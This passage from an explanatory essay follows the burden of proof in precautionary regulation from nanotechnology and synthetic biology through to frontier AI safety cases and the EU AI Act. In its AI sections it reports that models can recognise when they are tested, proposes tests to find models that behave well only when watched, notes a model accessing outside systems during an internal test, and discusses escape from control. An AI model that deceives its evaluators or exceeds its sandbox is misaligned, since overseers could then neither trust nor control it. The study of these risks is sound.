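The academies were strictest about free nanoparticles, meaning those not fixed inside another material. Engineers had begun to consider pouring reactive particles into polluted soil and groundwater to clean them up. The academies wanted governments to prohibit such deliberate releases until research had shown that the likely benefits outweighed the risks.

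Campaigners claimed the result as a victory. Corporate Watch (2004) pointed out that the academies wanted a full safety assessment before any nanoparticle ingredient went on sale, which was "in effect" a moratorium on new consumer products until the rules existed. That was a fair reading, because a firm can't sell a product that needs clearance until someone is ready to clear it.

### The 2007 Principles

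Meanwhile the market grew. *Nanotechnology*, by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, cites an inventory that listed 212 consumer products with nanomaterials in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later. In January 2007 campaigners and trade unionists met in Washington, and by July they had drafted the *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials*. The signatories included ETC and three groups familiar from Wingspread: SEHN, Montague's Environmental Research Foundation and the steelworkers' union.

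The coalition quoted the first sentence of the Wingspread statement, put the burden of proof on manufacturers and distributors, and summed up its position as "no health and safety data, no market". It also added two things missing from the Wingspread statement. The first was a reference to "serious harm", although the coalition's claim that some nanomaterials were *likely* to cause such harm went beyond what the early cell and animal studies could support. The second was a standard of proof, "a reasonable certainty of safety", which resembles the test that American law uses for food additives. The coalition also wanted the rules to cover products already on sale.

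| | Trigger | Who must prove what | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETC Group, 2002–03 | Particles found in cells and organs; possible future harm from molecular manufacturing | The proponent, to no stated standard | No commercial production of new nanomaterials; no molecular manufacturing, even in laboratories |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003 | A recognized risk, weighed against the risks of inaction | No fixed burden; planners seek the least risky workable option | Research goes on, ideally in one controlled program |
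| Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, 2004 | New properties at the nanoscale; release of free particles | The firm, as for a new chemical; for clean-up, benefits must outweigh risks | Research goes on; new ingredients await assessment; no free particles in clean-up |
| *Principles*, 2007 | Evidence that some nanomaterials may do serious harm | Makers and distributors, to a "reasonable certainty of safety" | No sale of untested nanomaterials, old or new |

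### Proof without an agreed test

A firm that tried to prove its powder safe on the coalition's terms in 2007 could not have relied on toxicity data for larger pieces of the same substance. Scientific advisers on both sides of the argument agreed that a substance's toxicity in bulk does not predict its toxicity at the nanoscale.

Part of the reason is that smaller particles have more surface for the same mass. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6, so it has 6/*d* units of surface per unit of volume. Shrinking the particles in a gram of powder from 1,000 nanometers to 10 therefore creates a hundred times as much surface that can react with cells. Safety limits usually specify a mass, such as milligrams per cubic meter of air, so a limit set for the coarser powder would allow a hundred times as much surface if applied to the finer one. Hansen and colleagues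 describe some rat studies in which surface area predicted lung damage better than mass did, and others that found no such relation. The firm would therefore not have known which unit to use when reporting its doses.

It was also unclear which properties to measure. Some experts recommended measuring up to sixteen physical and chemical characteristics, including shape and surface structure, while the usual tests covered two or three. There was no accepted way to measure how much of the material workers were breathing. The coalition demanded a full life-cycle assessment before sale, but its notes cite an estimate that scientists might not be able to carry one out until 2012. Taken literally, "no data, no market" could have kept all nanotechnology products, even harmless ones, off the market for five years.

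Research on carbon nanotubes shows how a single reassuring study can mislead. In 2001 researchers in Warsaw put soot containing nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs, found no measurable inflammation after four weeks, and concluded that working with it was unlikely to carry any health risk. ETC replied that tobacco smoke would probably pass the same test. In 2004 another team found inflammation and small nodules of damaged tissue in the lungs of mice, and the effect grew with the dose. In 2008 a third team put four kinds of nanotube into the body cavities of mice. Long ones produced inflammation like that from long asbestos fibers, while short ones caused no significant inflammation, so a firm could not have relied on tests of short tubes to show that long ones were safe.

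Critics could also object that squirting particles into an animal bypasses the defenses of its nose and throat. Companies including BASF and Bayer later published studies in which animals inhaled the material, and a 90-day test again found inflammation that rose with concentration. So industry could carry the burden of production for nanoparticles once it had a credible method, but getting one took years, and standardizing methods took longer. The OECD, whose test guidelines regulators rely on, adopted its first guideline written specifically for nanomaterials in 2017.

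Someone also had to pay for the basic science. Heselhaus notes that the polluter-pays principle does not settle who should pay, because nobody had established that nanomaterials pollute. He suggests that industry and the public share the cost. This seems sensible, since a firm that develops a good test method on its own has paid for something its competitors can use.

### What governments did

Governments at first asked for much less than the campaigners did. In early 2005 the British government replied to the academies' 21 recommendations (Hansard, 2005), mostly by promising research and reviews of existing rules. In September 2006 it invited firms to report data on their nanomaterials voluntarily. By the following April it had received six submissions.

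In its November 2007 principles, the Bush administration described existing statutes as adequate and told agencies to regulate "where scientific information supports action" (Bergeson & Campbell, *Bush Administration Releases Principles for Nanotechnology Environmental, Health, and Safety Oversight*). Agencies therefore still needed evidence before acting, at a time when the methods for producing it were missing. For industrial chemicals, the existing statute was the 1976 act, under which the EPA had struggled even to order tests.

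The European Commission took what Heselhaus calls a "rather modest approach", concluding in 2008 that EU law already covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle. The European Parliament disagreed the next year, arguing that laws could not address the risks in practice without suitable data and methods. The history of the EU's main chemicals law shows that Parliament had the stronger argument.

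The EU's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in June 2007. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more tests required at higher volumes. This shifts the burden of production to industry for both old and new chemicals. The burden of persuasion stays mostly with the authorities, because registration is not approval and they must still show an unacceptable risk to restrict a chemical. The exception is a list of especially hazardous substances, which a firm may continue to use only if it persuades the authorities to allow it.

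REACH originally contained no requirements specific to nanomaterials. A firm could register titanium dioxide in general and say little about its smallest particles. By early 2012, registrations for only seven substances identified a nanomaterial. The Commission amended the data requirements in 2018, and since January 2020 firms have had to describe each nanoform, or set of similar nanoforms, by features such as size, shape and surface treatment, and show that their safety data apply to it. The amendments also adjust the tests. For example, if the standard bacterial test for genetic damage is unsuitable for a firm's particles, the firm may have to use tests on mammalian cells instead. These requirements still applied in 2026. The Commission missed its target of proposing a broader revision of REACH by the end of 2025.

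Titanium dioxide, which the FDA had allowed, shows how much still depends on who bears the burden of proof. As a food coloring, it needed prior approval in the EU. In 2021 the EU's food safety authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it in food in 2022. That same year, an EU court annulled a decision to classify some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. For that classification, the authorities had to establish the hazard, and they had relied on a 1995 study of lung tumors in rats without properly accounting for how the particles clump. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. In both cases the side with the burden of proof lost, although the comparison is imperfect because eating and inhaling the powder are different risks with different evidence.

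### Synthetic biology and the opposite rule

The same demand soon spread to synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms or parts of organisms. In March 2012, 111 organizations endorsed *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, by Friends of the Earth's count. The document quoted the Wingspread statement's rule on the burden of proof and called for a moratorium on releasing or selling synthetic organisms. In 2010, an American presidential commission had found no reason for a moratorium and recommended "prudent vigilance" instead. A commentator for The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, thought that "prudent vigilance" "sounds meaty" but does little to slow the field, and that a burden of proof was arguably clearer. However, the coalition's moratorium was to last until governments had set a research agenda, considered alternatives and built a system of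 oversight, so a company could not end it however good its safety data were.

The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, first published in 2004. He argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict a technology. They must count the benefits people would lose as well as the harms they would avoid, and any restriction must be proportionate to the likely harm. This is roughly the old legal default with a stronger justification, and it would have allowed the sale of harmless nanoparticles that the coalition's rule would have kept off the market for a long time. But in 2004 regulators had no more reliable way to prove a nanoparticle dangerous than makers had to prove one safe, so More's rule would also have kept dangerous nanoparticles on sale.

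## Artificial intelligence: what would count as proof of safety

In 2023 the policy researcher Akash Wasil argued that AI companies should have to prove their models safe. Outside evaluators had begun testing new models for dangerous abilities, and some people in the field thought a company should be free to release a model if the evaluators found nothing wrong with it. Wasil objected that this put the burden of proof on the evaluators, so a dangerous model would count as safe if they missed something.

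He took American drug law as his example. A company would submit evidence for review by a government or government-approved body. He had in mind a standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, and admitted that nobody yet knew what evidence would meet it. A company might, for instance, show that it understood a model's inner workings well enough to explain why certain inputs led to certain outputs. He thought a full system of oversight would probably also check training runs before they began, but he left that for later.

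The next year, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed numerical risk thresholds in place of reasonable doubt. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show a regulator that it was keeping each kind of risk below a threshold the regulator had set. The paper's illustrative thresholds were 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

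The reactor figure has a unit of time, but the AI thresholds don't, so 1 in 100,000 could apply to one model, one year or the whole life of a company. If the limit applies to each model separately, a hundred models that only just meet it have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Testing alone could hardly show that a risk is as small as 1 in 100,000. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that *p* is below that level. The trials must also resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues noted that some models could already recognize when they were being tested.

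Wasil and colleagues also wanted evidence from inside the model. In one test they proposed, a developer receives perhaps a hundred models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when someone seems to be watching. The models all behave identically on the inputs the developer may use, so it has to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. Passing would be impressive, though deception that researchers have planted may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident. Developers could also offer mathematical guarantees about how they built the system. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of few such guarantees for the most capable models, and of no findings about model internals that could add much support to a safety argument.

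The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI vastly more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among the signatories, along with the prince and Steve Bannon.

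The conditions place a burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. Developers must meet it before development, and scientists and the public, rather than a regulator, judge whether they have. "Broad scientific consensus" is a demanding standard for a machine that nobody has built, although "broad" at least means that a few dissenters could not block it. Safety evidence alone could not satisfy the demand for public support, because people might reject superintelligence for other reasons, such as losing their jobs.

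### The safety case

The usual proposal for meeting the burden is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. The process starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, accepts or rejects it.

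Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for a company that wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account:

- **Scope:** the case covers this model, with this kind of access and an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to staff. It lapses once extra training or better tools have improved the model by more than a set allowance.
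- **Objective:** the chance of the system causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people stays below 1 in 10 million a year.
- **Argument:** the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a list of red lines.
- **Evidence:** experts explain where they drew the red lines, testers report what the model could do, outsiders report on their attempts to make it misbehave, and analysts forecast how much it might improve after release.

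In this sketch, ability tests can show that a model failed to design a pathogen, but they do not yield a probability like 1 in 10 million. Someone has to use judgment to argue that a model below the red lines is that unlikely to kill a thousand people, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the argument succeeds. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

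The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities also stops working as models improve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. A company whose models can mount serious cyberattacks has to argue instead that its safeguards will work, or that the models will not use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody knew how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

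Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, while critics say they create false confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but argues that research on safety cases for AI covers too little of a system's life cycle. In older industries, engineers keep revising the case as they learn how the system behaves in use.

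### When a company judges its own case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

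Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, but an arrangement of this kind shifts only the burden of production, which means that the company does the tests and writes the argument. The burden of persuasion does not shift, because the company also decides whether its argument is good enough. A research team may well have to persuade skeptical colleagues, which provides some check, but those colleagues work for the same firm and face the same competitors.

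Outsiders can make the evidence more reliable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside in November 2026. The burden of persuasion would shift only if an inconclusive finding from such a group or a regulator were enough to stop a release.

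### Proof before release

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring. It classes other uses as high-risk if they could seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists software for sorting job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties.

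| Type of AI | What the provider must do | Who checks | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring | Test the system, manage and document its risks, and declare that it complies | Usually the provider | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | The same, as part of the product's existing safety checks | Often an outside body | From August 2, 2028 |
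| The most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce large-scale risks | The provider, with the Commission supervising | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

This shift is broader than the Commission's case-by-case rule of 2000, but it mostly concerns the burden of production. A provider that checks its own hiring software can sell it without anyone's approval, and an authority that later wants it off the market has to find something wrong with it. For a medical device that needs an outside body's certificate, the manufacturer also bears the burden of persuasion, because an unconvinced inspector can keep the device off the market.

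The EU's AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider has to argue otherwise. A provider whose argument fails takes on more duties but can still put the model on the market.

The Act also suffers from a shortage of agreed tests, as nanotechnology did. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The delay was one of the reasons for postponing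 the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only provided more time. The late standards are some evidence for this view, but the drafters may equally have underestimated a task that was worth doing.

Outside the EU, developers face lighter duties. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to get approval. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and offers to help companies develop better practices. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported a California bill on independent assessments.

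One legal argument from 2025 is that international law already obliges states to regulate AI despite uncertainty about its risks. The International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change gives this some support, because it treated plausible signs of risk as enough to trigger a state's duty of care, but the court was not considering AI. Even if the argument is right, the duty falls on governments, which could meet it by funding their own inspectors, without requiring companies to prove that their systems are safe.

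### Proof in court after harm

In a lawsuit, by contrast, the injured person normally has to prove the case. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. Courts would have presumed the link between the fault and what the system did in some circumstances. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

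The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member countries must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants still have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one was likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut that presumption. Someone hurt by a faulty AI system therefore doesn't have to explain how a neural network works, which most claimants couldn't do.

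A 2026 piece in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* argues that liability after the fact is not enough for AI. There are good reasons to agree where the harm could be very large. A company can't pay damages far beyond what it owns, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never find out which model the attacker used. Liability may be enough for a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice.

### Does the demand amount to a ban?

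Critics told Wasil in 2023 that requiring proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt would mean banning AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. Some who sympathized with him preferred a burden of evidence, under which a company would report how hard it had looked for problems and what it had found. Companies could do that, but a search that found nothing would again count as safety. This was Wasil's original complaint, although the company would now do the searching.

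A regulator can avoid this choice by approving one step at a time. It might accept a case for training a model in isolation, then for use by a few hundred staff, then for limited release, with each step producing evidence for the next. Drug trials work roughly this way. With AI, however, even the early steps can cause harm. The OpenAI model that reached outside systems did so before release, so even the first case would need good evidence that the isolation works.

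The regulator would also have to accept different kinds of evidence. Testing a finished model for deception is hard because a deceptive model may evade detection, and it could be easier to train a model in a way that prevents deception. If the regulator accepted only test results, companies would have little reason to work on such training methods.

The critics were right about the most capable models under the strictest standard, and people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would presumably accept that result. But they were wrong about AI in general because some products can be tested against a clear standard. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays can compare the software's errors with those of radiologists, and a regulator can decide how many are acceptable.

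### Rivals and lost benefits

Another objection is that careful developers will wait for approval while careless ones go ahead. Opponents of a halt to molecular manufacturing made this argument in 2003, and it is stronger for AI, where several companies and countries are already competing. The obvious reply is to bind all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted AI labs to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

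In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since a shared duty to demonstrate safeguards would shift the burden of proof. But OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until somebody does, a lab could agree to the principle and change very little.

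Delay also harms people, as Sunstein pointed out about drugs. An AI regulator could hold back a system that would have helped find new treatments. Regulators should weigh those losses against the losses from releasing a dangerous system.

Industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle", which requires lawmakers to consider how a rule would affect innovation. In 2025 Kim Kaivanto of Lancaster University argued that it is compatible with the precautionary principle as long as both take their weak forms, because each then requires regulators to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. In his view, regulators should block a technology if wrongly blocking it would do relatively little harm, allow it if wrongly blocking it would do relatively great harm, and wait and monitor in cases between the two.

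Kaivanto sees a use for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product on a limited scale under supervision and both firms and regulators learn the costs. Under the amended AI Act, every EU country should have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2027. However, Kaivanto's argument does not reconcile innovation with the strong version of precaution, and a sandbox is safe only for products whose failures can be contained within it.

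### Models, uses and resilience

In 2024 the economist Bronwyn Howell argued that rules should target particular uses of AI. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, whereas a bank regulator knows what a bad lending decision looks like. This is sensible for lending and hiring, and the AI Act's high-risk list takes much the same approach. Such rules do not help with harms that occur before anyone puts the model to a particular use, such as a break-in by a model still being tested, or with criminals who ignore the rules. In both cases, only the developer could have supplied evidence in time.

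In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose relying less on making the model itself safe. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on the technology's capabilities. They favor a broad set of defenses and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can survive a cyberattack whether the attacker used an approved model, a stolen one or none at all.

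Resilience also affects how much proof a regulator should ask for. If hospitals and power grids can recover quickly, a mistaken approval does less damage, and a lower standard of proof is reasonable. But somebody still has to judge how resilient society is, and backups would do little good if people permanently lost control of an AI system.
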